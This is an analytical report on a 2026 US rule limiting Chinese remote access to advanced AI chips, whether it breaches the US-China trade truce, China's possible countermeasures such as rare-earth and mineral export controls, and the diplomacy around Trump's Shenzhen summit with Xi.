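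A fair version of the narrow reading would also forbid close substitutes for the suspended measures. Otherwise, Washington could suspend the affiliates rule and then issue an identical rule under another name, which would make the truce worthless. Beijing is alert to this possibility with tariffs. When it renewed its tariff suspension in November, the office of its tariff commission noted that the US planned to use a different law to replace tariffs that it said had been ruled invalid. The office promised to adjust China's own tariffs in response.

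The November rule overlaps with the affiliates rule but is not a close substitute for it. Suppose a blacklisted Chinese company owns 60% of a Beijing cloud-computing firm that is not itself blacklisted. Under the affiliates rule, the cloud firm would face its parent's restrictions, which can cover quite ordinary American equipment. While the truce lasts, the firm can buy that equipment on the same terms as other Chinese companies, and the November rule does not change this. It needs a licence to buy H200s with or without the affiliates rule, because it is Chinese. Under the November rule, a data centre in Malaysia also needs a licence to supply the firm with a large amount of computing power from advanced chips. The truce never mentioned this kind of remote access.

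The rule looks much worse for Washington on the broad reading. The US Commerce Department said it was designed to stop companies circumventing "existing restrictions" through data centres in third countries. If it did only that, it would be enforcement rather than escalation. This defence is fairly convincing for the licences on shipments to the five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It is weak for remote access, because renting had been legal and the department was adding a restriction while calling it enforcement of an old one.

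Washington's better reply is that Trump allowed H200 sales a month after the truce began, which loosened the controls considerably. Over the whole year, the United States made it easier for Chinese companies to buy good chips but harder to rent large numbers of them. Whether that counts as escalation depends on how much each change matters, and Beijing made the first matter less by discouraging purchases. Still, a promise not to escalate would normally mean not making things worse than they were when the truce began, and it is not obvious that Washington has made them worse overall.

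Existing data centres have until 17 February to get licences, more than five weeks after the truce is due to expire on 10 January. Unless the two governments extend the truce again, that deadline cannot break it. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the main issue was what conditions the two sides would have to meet for an extension. Beijing could make changes to the rule one of those conditions, whether or not the rule breaks the current terms.

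### If Congress passes a law

The American side of the truce consists of promises by the president, which federal agencies carried out through rules and notices, and Congress made no promises of its own. But Beijing made its deal with the United States, and a Chinese company that had lost access to chips would not care which branch of the American government made the promise and which broke it. Trump could also veto a bill, so he would share responsibility for any he signed.

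Under the narrow reading, the truce allows the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, because none of them would revive a measure it suspended.

The bills differ more on a broad reading of the truce. The MATCH Act would be the clearest escalation, because it is meant to deny China chipmaking equipment and maintenance that it can now get. The Chip Security Act is easier to defend, since a buyer who obeys the existing rules would lose little by having its chips located. Beijing would have a stronger complaint about the AI Overwatch Act once Congress used it to block a sale that the administration had approved, because the act would not restrict anything by itself. None of the truce's published terms covers laws passed by Congress.

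Even on the narrow reading, Congress could break the truce by ordering the US Commerce Department to enforce the affiliates rule before 10 January. The department would have to comply, and Trump could not keep his promise to Xi.

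## What countermeasures China could take, and whether the threat was credible

China had several ways to retaliate against the United States for the November rule, and it had used most of them before. As of 5 December it had announced no countermeasures. A week after the commerce ministry's threat, China renewed a concession on critical minerals that would otherwise have expired.

### What officials threatened and what analysts inferred

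The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted but did not say what they would be. More specific ideas came from journalists, analysts and earlier disputes.

On the day of the threat, Stan, citing Bloomberg, pointed out that China could restore its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States by letting the ban's suspension expire on 27 November. The same article described an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps exporting critical minerals. The published terms contain no such bargain, but if both governments understood the truce that way, withholding minerals would be the obvious response to a new chip rule.

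A week later, Zhou Mi, who works at a research institute under the commerce ministry, gave the closest thing to an official hint. "We do have many options," he said in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), adding that China's response would depend on how much American actions hurt Chinese companies. Zhou did not list the options, and he does not speak for the ministry.

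### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric motors, hard drives and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the magnets. No other Chinese export would be as hard for American industry to replace.

China's Export Control Law lets the commerce ministry require a licence for goods with military uses. The exporter must name the foreign buyer and the final use, and the ministry then has up to 45 working days to decide. Officials can therefore cut supplies without a ban by asking for more documents and taking all the time the rules allow.

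In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By May, its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. The European price of dysprosium, which helps magnets keep their strength when hot, roughly tripled within weeks. Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets. The licence requirement applied to exports to every country, so it also hurt European and Japanese carmakers who had no part in the dispute.

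Beijing could revive the much wider controls it announced in October 2025 and later suspended, but doing so before 10 January would openly end the truce. Delaying licences would be less obvious. US officials were complaining before the threat that magnets were arriving too slowly, according to the Bloomberg report that Stan cited. Those delays can't have been a response to the November rule, but they show how hard this kind of pressure is to detect. If Chinese officials had started delaying licences on 18 November, American buyers might not have known for weeks whether they were facing retaliation or ordinary bureaucracy.

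Chinese magnet makers lose sales whenever the ministry restricts exports, and their customers look for other suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China will keep its advantage for some time, but each restriction makes such investments easier to justify.

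### Gallium, germanium and antimony

The ban on these three materials began as retaliation for US chip controls. On 3 December 2024, a day after the Biden administration widened those controls, China's commerce ministry published Announcement No. 46. Guangxi News' *Export controls on dual-use items to the United States partly suspended* (2026) reprints its terms. The first clause bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, China will "in principle" refuse licences to send gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and will check the buyers and uses of graphite more strictly.

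In the announcement, China also threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who breaks these rules by passing Chinese-origin goods to American buyers. A trader in Thailand could therefore break Chinese law by selling Chinese antimony to a customer in Texas.

In November 2025 China suspended only the second clause, for a year. The ban on military sales stayed in force, and civilian buyers still needed ordinary licences. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, stressed this point in a Voice of America report that Alaska Native News ran as *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing could still refuse or delay a shipment during the suspension.

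Gallium is used in radar and fast-charging electronics, germanium in night-vision equipment and optical fibre, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a total Chinese ban on exporting gallium and germanium could reduce American output by $3.4 billion. That loss would be very small for the whole economy but would fall mainly on chipmakers and defence suppliers.

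The price of antimony trioxide in Rotterdam had already more than tripled during 2024, to about $39,000 a tonne, before China announced the ban, so the ban can't explain the increase. Supplies were tight, and China had introduced a licence requirement for antimony that September. Antimony still reached the United States through third countries after the ban, much as restricted chips have reached China. American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply in the following months.

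These minerals earn China little money compared with its other exports, so banning them costs it less than most forms of retaliation.

### Blacklists and cases against American companies

China has several blacklists. The commerce ministry can put a foreign company on its "unreliable entity list" and bar it from trading with or investing in China. It can also put a company on an export control list, which stops Chinese firms from selling it dual-use goods. A 2021 law against foreign sanctions also allows the government to freeze a target's assets, refuse visas and forbid Chinese companies to deal with the target. Under the truce, China has eased its restrictions on 27 American entities, but it could reimpose them by issuing a short notice.

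How much a listing hurts depends on the company. An American missile maker sells nothing to China and may be barely affected, unless it needs Chinese parts. A medical equipment company that sells to Chinese hospitals could lose a large part of its business.

The drawback for China is that other foreign companies become nervous about investing there. The commerce ministry evidently cares about this. In a 1 December statement, carried in Jiemian News' *Commerce ministry spokesperson on the US business risk advisory on China* (2026), it cited a survey in which 92% of American companies in China said they were profitable there. The ministry was using the figure to persuade companies to stay, though it also gives an idea of how much American business Beijing could threaten.

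Chinese regulators can also open cases against individual companies. China's competition authority began investigating Nvidia in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that the company had broken competition law. The case concerned Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, which China had approved in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. US export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling those customers its best chips. Chinese law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's annual sales.

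According to the White House, China promised in the 2025 deal to end its investigations of American chip companies, so Washington would regard a new case against Nvidia as a breach of the truce. Nvidia would also be a strange target. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, told The Straits Times that the Chinese see Jensen Huang as "one of their best friends in the United States". Punishing his company would give him less reason to argue for selling to China. Beijing would do better to pick an American company that had supported the controls, or one that Chinese customers could easily replace.

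### Buying fewer American chips

China can restrict purchases of American chips informally. Regulators tell technology companies to stop ordering, as they did with the H20 in 2025, and the companies usually obey. Because regulators don't have to publish an order, Beijing can deny the policy or drop it quietly.

Buying fewer Nvidia chips would achieve little as retaliation. Beijing was already restricting purchases of H200s before the November rule, so Nvidia had few such sales left to lose. Many American supporters of export controls would also welcome the reduction.

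The November rule also made refusing US chips more damaging for China. Chinese companies stand to lose access to computing power they rent abroad. Washington is also trying to stop chip smuggling, which the Institute for Progress had expected to provide 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times. If Beijing also refused the chips that Washington still allows, China's own AI companies would suffer most.

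### Autumn 2025 as a test

China's clearest retaliation against a US export control followed the affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended US restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries, many of them in ordinary businesses. China's commerce ministry said that day that it would take "necessary measures", the vaguer of the two phrases Chinese officials used in November 2026.

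On 9 October the ministry announced controls on five more rare earths, on the equipment and know-how for processing them, and on some batteries and superhard materials. It also copied the American method of controlling foreign products, requiring companies outside China to get a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the goods' value. The ministry would review chipmakers' requests for materials for advanced chips case by case, and would generally refuse requests from foreign militaries.

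The reply was faster than the ten-day delay suggests, because China's National Day holiday ran from 1 to 8 October and the ministry acted on the first working day after it. The rules were too long to write in two working days, so officials must have prepared most of them earlier and waited for a reason to use them.

Trump answered on 10 October by threatening an extra 100% tariff and controls on important software. Within three weeks the two governments agreed to the truce, which suspended both sets of controls.

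Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this that retaliation works. Washington had long resisted bargaining over export controls that it justified on security grounds, but it suspended one for a year. The Straits Times says that China's export controls "helped pressure Washington to back down". But China mostly got back the position it had held in September. China also frightened European and Japanese companies, which would have needed Chinese permission for goods made and sold far from China.

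The 2025 case makes the threat of November 2026 more believable in one respect, because Beijing acted even though a tariff truce was in force then too and Trump was due to meet Xi within weeks. But the American measure in 2025, the affiliates rule, restricted thousands of companies immediately, while the November rule mainly affects Chinese companies that rent a lot of computing power abroad, and their existing suppliers have until 17 February to get licences.

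### When Beijing acted and when it only complained

Other disputes show how often Beijing acts on its warnings. In August 2026, well into the truce, it retaliated against several US measures unrelated to AI chips. The US Federal Communications Commission had restricted Chinese telecoms equipment, drones and testing laboratories. On 31 July, a day after the two governments' trade negotiators spoke by video, the Department of Homeland Security put more than 40 Chinese entities on a forced-labour blacklist.

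Five days later China tightened controls on drone parts sold to the United States, opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasure list, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). It also acted against American testing companies. Much of this mirrored earlier US measures. The commerce ministry called the package "generally restrained" and said it would take further countermeasures if Washington insisted on new restrictions.

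| US step | Chinese wording | Chinese action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first major chip controls | The US was abusing export controls | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | About two months |
| December 2024: wider chip controls | "Necessary measures" | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | One day |
| September 2025: affiliates rule | "Necessary measures" | Rare-earth controls and others | Ten days |
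| May 2026: guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries | In June, urged the US to correct its mistakes | None announced | n/a |
| July 2026: chip measures proposed for the defence bill | Curbs threatened supply chains | None announced | n/a |
| July 2026: forced-labour listings, after earlier telecoms curbs | "Necessary countermeasures" | Drone controls, blacklists and an investigation | Five days |
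| November 2026: remote access and chip shipments | Countermeasures if Washington persisted | None announced by 5 December | 19 days so far |

The wording of China's warnings is a poor guide to what it does next. The phrase "necessary measures" came before the two largest acts of retaliation in the table, while the more specific threat in November 2026 had led to no action after 19 days. In August, the ministry used the word "countermeasures" when it was already taking them.

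The size of the American step seems to matter more. The May guidance mostly restated an existing requirement, and the July proposals were not yet law, so Beijing had little to retaliate against. The affiliates rule and the 2024 chip controls caused immediate harm. Based on that pattern, the November rule should have drawn a response, because it restricted a previously legal business that Chinese AI companies relied on.

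The rule also met the condition the ministry set in August, when it promised further countermeasures against new restrictions. The ministry may have meant only restrictions like those it was responding to then. Even so, by November Beijing had made two conditional threats that arguably covered the rule, and had carried out neither.

Beijing has not responded yet but still could. It took two months to respond in 2022, although it has reacted much faster since.

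### The mineral suspension and the weeks after the threat

On 24 November, a week after the threat and three days before the deadline, the commerce ministry announced it would extend the mineral suspension. The new period runs from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

Zhou Mi presented the decision as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The extension was cautious, however, at two months compared with a year for the first suspension. Beijing will therefore soon have another chance to restore the ban without announcing new restrictions.

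Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang only the day before, after Trump's public appeal, so some people saw the extension as a reward. Wilder thought China had probably planned it before Huang's return but might have announced it several days early to send Trump a message. The notice, published by Xinhua, is dated 23 November, which supports his view that the extension was already planned. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of New York, so officials had probably decided on it before Nvidia's announcement, though they could already have known of Trump's appeal.

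The US blacklisting of Megaspeed, also on 23 November, did not stop the extension. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, bringing China closer to fulfilling a promise it made in May. The Straits Times found no evidence that any of these events were connected.

Washington kept up its pressure after China's warnings. On 25 November it announced plans for new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20% rate for China, according to Alaska Native News. On 30 November three US agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, citing laws and regulations that Beijing had introduced in 2026.

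The commerce ministry answered the warning on 1 December with complaints about the remote-access rule, more than 20 steps by the Federal Communications Commission, US sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and planned limits on American investment in China. It called the US measures bullying and said that they departed from the leaders' consensus. It urged the United States to stop, but did not announce countermeasures or even repeat its threat. It also described the new Chinese laws as "defensive" and told foreign companies that obeyed them not to worry.

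### The new controls on robots

On 30 November, two weeks after the November rule, the ministry announced new export controls on legged robots, which take effect on 29 December. ChinaTechNews' *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026), a reprint of an Australian ABC report, placed them "amid the fallout from the Nvidia scandal". The timing is consistent with retaliation but does not prove it.

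The official text of the announcement gives little support for this. It names no country and does not mention chips. Exporters will need a licence for a four-legged robot that meets any of several thresholds, such as weighing at least 80 kilograms with its battery or reaching 20 kilometres an hour. The controls also cover powerful robot joints, and some software and know-how for every type of legged robot, including systems for training AI models. The ministry said the items had military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that the controls met China's non-proliferation duties, as Xinhua reported in *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026).

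Governments often give security reasons for commercial or political decisions, so the ministry's explanation does not prove its motive. The design of the rules is better evidence. They apply to buyers everywhere, whereas the 2024 mineral ban and the August drone controls singled out the United States. They also exclude most finished two-legged robots, although the United States had restricted imports of new foreign-made humanoids earlier in the year. If China had wanted to retaliate for that restriction, it would probably have started with humanoids.

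Retaliation also works badly if the other side can't tell it has happened. In August the ministry openly said which American measures it was answering. It made no such connection here, and the next day it complained about the chip rule without mentioning robots.

China's robot export controls give Beijing leverage it can use later, since it can grant or refuse licences to American buyers. They also hurt Chinese business. Shares in Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, fell by as much as 9.2%, according to *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026).

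### Was the threat credible?

China was able to carry out the threat, and American officials had little reason to assume it was bluffing. China had cut off minerals within a day in 2024, forced Washington to bargain in 2025 and retaliated during the truce in August 2026.

China's willingness to act against this rule is much more doubtful. Letting the mineral suspension expire would have been easy to do and to reverse, and American officials would have understood it at once. Beijing decided against it a week after threatening countermeasures. It also announced no smaller measure, such as the kind of blacklisting it used in August.

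A common explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect its talks with Trump. Before the Shenzhen summit, Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution said the Chinese wanted to "prolong this fragile stability", according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blamed divisions inside the US administration for the latest curbs. That would give them reason to stay on good terms with the president. Zhou spoke of having "some patience" while Washington's agencies worked out what they wanted.

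This explains the timing of the threat and the first days of silence quite well. It is weaker as a general rule, because Beijing retaliated in October 2025, three weeks before the Busan meeting, and again in August 2026, the month before Xi visited Washington. Beijing evidently thinks retaliating before a summit can sometimes be useful. The restraint also continued after the Shenzhen talks ended. The meeting between Trump and Xi due in Florida in December could explain that too, but with four meetings in a year, there is nearly always another one to protect.

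China probably had two other reasons not to retaliate in November. The Straits Times noted that Xi faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and has reason to want a quiet year in foreign affairs. The rule's effect was also still uncertain, so China would have been retaliating before it knew how much harm the rule would do. The US Commerce Department will review applications case by case, and if it approves most of them, Chinese companies will lose much less than the text of the rule suggests.

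Zhao Minghao of Fudan University gave the most convincing account of how the threat was meant to work. He told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips went further. On this view, the threat was aimed mainly at the next American rule and the enforcement of this one. That would fit the ministry's condition that Washington "persist" and explain why Beijing renewed the mineral suspension for only two months.

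If China meant to deter the United States, the early results were poor. Washington kept the rule, blacklisted Megaspeed within a week and announced new tariff plans two days later. It had issued no further general chip rule by 5 December, but the defence bill and the next Congress could still bring one, and nobody outside the administration knows whether it decided against any measures because of China.

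The coming deadlines will test Zhao's account. The truce expires on 10 January and the suspension of the mineral ban on 27 January, three weeks before existing data centres must have their licences. Unless Beijing extends the suspension again, it will have to decide whether to restore the ban before it has seen the rule fully enforced. Another extension would be consistent with patience, but if Washington then refused licences on a large scale and China still did nothing, it would be hard to keep calling the threat credible.

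## What part the warnings played in Trump's visit to Shenzhen

The day after China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump. There are three plausible reasons Beijing did both. It may have hoped to stop or soften the November rule, or it may have wanted bargaining leverage. Or the ministries may have made a routine protest and kept it separate from a summit that both presidents wanted.

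### The week before the talks

China kept up diplomatic contact with the United States while it complained. On 12 November, Mao accused the United States of fabricating spy stories but also said the two governments were in close contact about the presidents' meetings. The next day, as she criticised the "abuse" of export controls, officials from both countries held the first Board of Trade meeting by video. They also planned an early meeting of the board's working group on agriculture, according to Michelle Ng.

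Trump left Washington on 16 November, the day the US Commerce Department released the rule, and stopped in Manila before flying to China, as The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026) reported. He was already on his trip when the two Chinese ministries condemned the rule on 17 November. Xi was also about to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders, so cancelling Trump's visit would have overshadowed his own summit. The ministries could protest loudly with little risk that anyone would take it as a threat to call off the visit.

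### The airport and the guesthouse

Xi met Trump at the foot of the aircraft steps on 18 November, with a guard of honour, both national anthems and a flypast. Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. Xi explained that Trump and his wife had met him at the airport in September and that China had a tradition of returning courtesies, Xinhua reported in Chinese.

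If Xi was returning a courtesy from September, his staff had probably planned the welcome before the rule came out, so the welcome is poor evidence of what Beijing thought about the rule. But Xi could still have sent someone more junior, which American officials would have noticed, and he chose not to.

The presidents talked for about an hour the next afternoon at Kylin Villa, a secluded state guesthouse. The meeting then extended into an unplanned lunch, which delayed their three-way session with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, according to China Money Network. Bessent and Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the rule, accompanied Trump. He Lifeng, who had negotiated the truce extension with Bessent, attended for China. The presidents therefore had with them the officials they would have needed to bargain over remote access.

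Trump called Xi a friend and said they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. Xi said Trump's efforts to improve relations would "go down in history". Xi came closest to the chip dispute when he said the two countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve, and that "escalation should be prevented". This wording comes from China's official English account, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone published as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

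### Trump's remarks on the Huang affair

Trump played down the spy allegation during the trip. *‘A beautiful woman’* (Bandelin, 2026) reports that on 16 November he said Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia "certainly isn't a bad idea". China Money Network also quotes him as saying that people considered "any pretty woman that comes from China" to be a spy.

Trump publicly doubted the story, which put him closer to Beijing's position than to what US intelligence reportedly believes, but he kept the chip restrictions. The allegation does not seem to have been his reason for the controls, although it may have mattered more to Congress and some of his officials.

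It is unclear whether Trump discussed the Huang affair with Xi. Before the trip, US officials told reporters they expected him to leave the suspected intelligence operation out of the talks (Teige, 2026, *Trump May Sidestep Nvidia in Xi Talks*). Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the spying allegations had not come up in the bilateral meeting (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But that same day, the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos reported that Trump said he had touched on Huang's resignation with Xi (Diniar, 2026, *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok, Trump Akui Sempat Singgung Mundurnya Bos*).

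Both accounts could be true. Trump might have mentioned that Huang had resigned without raising the spying claim, or he might have brought it up over lunch, outside the formal meeting. Neither American account describes Trump confronting Xi about espionage.

### What each side said about the talks

China published a readout, the official summary a government issues after a meeting. The American account comes mostly from interviews Trump and Bessent gave in the following days, so it is less formal and harder to compare.

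| Subject | Chinese readout | Trump and Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and export controls | Nothing | The H200 remains the best chip China can buy, and the US has "curtailed" remote access |
| AI safety | Xi wants the countries to work together on risks and keep AI under human control | "Minimum guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions |
| Trade | The two sides should address each other's concerns | A "robust discussion", with no details |
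| The spy allegation | Nothing | Not raised in the meeting, according to Bessent |
| What comes next | An action plan for the relationship | Another meeting in Miami in December |

China's silence on chips is striking, because two days earlier its commerce ministry had accused Washington of departing from the leaders' consensus. In the readout, Xi says the key to good relations is for both sides to act on that consensus. He may have had the rule in mind, but he would probably have said this anyway, because in September, well before the rule existed, he had called for turning the presidents' vision into action.

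Xi's remarks on AI had become milder since September. At the Washington talks that month, he said China and the United States should each play to their strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's Chinese readout. That was about as close as he came to complaining about technology restrictions. In November, three days after a major new restriction, he spoke only about AI's safety risks and human control, according to the readout. Beijing could have reused the September line if it had wanted Xi to press Trump publicly about the rule.

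Xi may have referred indirectly to the dispute in one new line, which said that communication between the two presidents' teams should "keep pace" with the presidents' own diplomacy. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks Beijing blamed divisions in Trump's administration for the new curbs. If she is right, the line would be a polite way of saying so. It could equally be a standard request for more meetings.

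Xinhua's shorter English story, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), leaves out the line about managing differences and preventing escalation, so many foreign readers will have seen even less of the disagreement.

The Americans talked about chips quite freely. Bessent said that, after Trump had taken a "very firm line", the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. It isn't clear from this whether he meant that Trump had been firm with Xi in the meeting or was just describing Trump's policy. He also said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips.

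In Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that Nvidia might be allowed to sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, because by then Nvidia would have something better. The H200 sales rested on the same idea, that China can buy American chips once they are no longer the best. It is hard to call this a concession to Xi. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the decision might not be his, as ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) pointed out. Nvidia had also said that week that it had stopped shipping H200s, the less advanced chips China could already buy, because of Beijing's import restrictions.

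### What they agreed, and what they left open

The clearest joint commitment in the Chinese readout is to write an "action plan" for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The readout does not describe the plan's contents or give a deadline for it.

Bessent described a more specific agreement on AI, which he called one of the trip's main achievements. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Such an agreement would go a good deal further than the one Xi and Joe Biden reached in November 2024, which said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

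The Chinese readout supports this only in part. In it, Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, but the readout does not mention military decisions or list AI among the points the two sides agreed on. Bessent's account may well be accurate, but for now it rests on his word. He did not explain what counts as a major action or how either country would check that the other was complying.

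Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists an AI dialogue among September's outcomes, so officials may have to define the guardrails there. None of this affects the chip dispute, since two countries can agree to keep humans in charge of weapons while one refuses to supply the other with computing power.

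The presidents made less progress on trade. US officials had said before the trip that they would not announce any Board of Trade agreements, and the presidents set no start date for the cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods. Trump asked Xi to buy more from American farmers. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was fairly easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls, and that a deal could help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

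The presidents said they would keep the truce that runs until 10 January, according to BigGo Finance, but they did not extend it. They also reached no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) noted.

The only formal document involving both presidents was a declaration with Putin, which covers United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks but has nothing on chips, tariffs or AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Trump told reporters on 20 November that the three-way meeting was one of the most momentous summits in many years (Xinhua, *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous*, 2026), but ABC News said he had come home with no tangible diplomatic breakthroughs (*Trump China trip*, 2026).

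### Were the warnings meant to stop or soften the rule?

If Beijing was trying to stop the rule, it should have made its strongest threat before the US Commerce Department acted. But Beijing threatened countermeasures only after the rule was out, though it could have done so when reporters asked Mao about the coming curbs.

When China's commerce ministry published its threat on the morning of 17 November, Washington time, Beijing could still have hoped to get the rule withdrawn or weakened. The Federal Register did not publish the rule until 19 November, and US agencies can pull a document before publication. The US Commerce Department had about two days to reconsider, but it went ahead with the rule.

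By 5 December there was no public sign that Washington had changed or delayed the rule. The day after the summit, Bessent had spoken of the limits on remote access as settled. The commerce ministry was still complaining about them on 1 December, which would have been unlikely if Trump had privately promised to drop them.

The rule's softer provisions, such as case-by-case review and the 90 days it gives existing data centres, are weak evidence that officials feared Beijing's reaction. Officials wrote them before the ministry made its threat, and American exporters and foreign data-centre operators had their own reasons to want them. The best evidence that the prospect of Chinese retaliation slowed Washington down is that Lutnick reportedly held back earlier curbs because he feared a trade war. But he did so before the threat, and he lost the argument.

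The warnings had failed as pressure on the rule by early December. Their failure doesn't prove that Beijing never meant them as pressure, and Chinese diplomats may have said more in private. But the timing suggests that stopping the rule was not the main aim of their public warnings.

### Were they a position to bargain from?

A bargaining threat has to give the other side a reason to offer something, but it doesn't have to change the rule at once. If China meant its warnings as this kind of threat, its officials would probably have raised chips in Shenzhen, made clear what they wanted, and withheld whatever they could offer in return until they got it.

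The conditional wording of the threat is consistent with bargaining. Beijing could also offer to extend its suspension of the minerals ban, which was due to expire eight days after the talks. Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Xi's team should "negotiate night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team before the next summit.

The meeting and its aftermath fit less well with the idea that Xi went to Shenzhen to trade minerals for remote access. No public account of the meeting describes him asking for changes to the rule, let alone offering minerals in exchange. Five days later China extended the suspension without any visible American concession on chips. If Xi had wanted that trade, the extension would have given up his best leverage.

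This explanation could still hold if Trump promised something in private, or if the two-month extension was meant to keep the minerals available for later talks. The second is more plausible, since Washington has done nothing since then that looks like keeping a private promise. In that case, the threat would have been preparation for December and January and played little part in Shenzhen itself.

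It is also unclear what Beijing would have asked for. It was keeping H200s out of China, so asking for more of them would have been odd. The obvious demand would have been to let Chinese companies rent chips abroad again, but Bessent was presenting the end of those rentals as an achievement.

### Or a routine protest kept apart from the summit?

On this account, the ministries complain because the United States has done something harmful and silence would look weak, while the presidents go ahead with their meeting. As this account would lead one to expect, China gave the visitors a full welcome, said little about chips in its readout and did not retaliate quickly, and its ministries complained again after the visitors had gone home.

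Both men had reasons to want a pleasant summit. Trump was looking for farm sales after a bad election. Xi was hosting a large regional gathering and, as Ng observed, could show that Beijing could still work with Washington. Afterwards, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Trump had called Shenzhen "immaculate", and quoted Chinese observers who thought relations were improving (Shen and Wang, 2026, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*).

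Some Chinese analysts evidently hadn't expected the summit to settle the technology dispute. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called it the "friendliest, most positive" meeting of the year between the two presidents, but warned against "excessive illusions" and said it would not change America's basic decision to compete with China.

The commerce ministry used stronger language than it had in June, and stronger than a standard complaint needed, so "routine" doesn't describe the warnings well. The chip dispute wasn't completely separate from the visit either, because Xi's remark about preventing escalation could apply to it as well as to anything else.

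Still, this explanation accounts for the visit itself better than the other two. The protest was unusually sharp, but Chinese officials handled it in the usual way, leaving it to the ministries and keeping it out of the presidents' public business. The record doesn't rule out that Xi pushed harder over lunch, but if he did, it had produced no visible result two weeks later.

### What is left for Miami

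Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters expects them to leave the tariff cuts and the future of the truce for that meeting. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view" and that the United States wanted to reduce its risks from China without cutting economic ties.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so Xi may find it harder to get concessions after the new members take office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told China Money Network that Democrats were signalling they would press the administration for strict controls on advanced AI chips, and that Beijing sensed "a storm coming". Lawmakers were also close to a deal on banning Chinese cars. A promise from Trump in December could therefore be less reliable by February, so Beijing has reason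 to seek one soon and in writing.

Miami should help show whether China meant the November threat as a bargaining tool. That will look much more likely if China makes changes to the remote-access rule a condition for extending the truce. If it extends the truce without seeking those changes, the protest will look more like a formality.

The rule could also become milder without any deal. The US Commerce Department can revise it once the comment period ends in January, and might raise the computing threshold or take Brazil off the list of five countries. Trump could then give Xi part of what Xi wanted and call it an ordinary response to public comments. But Malaysian data centre operators and Brazilian buyers would welcome the same changes, so outsiders would struggle to tell who had persuaded Trump.
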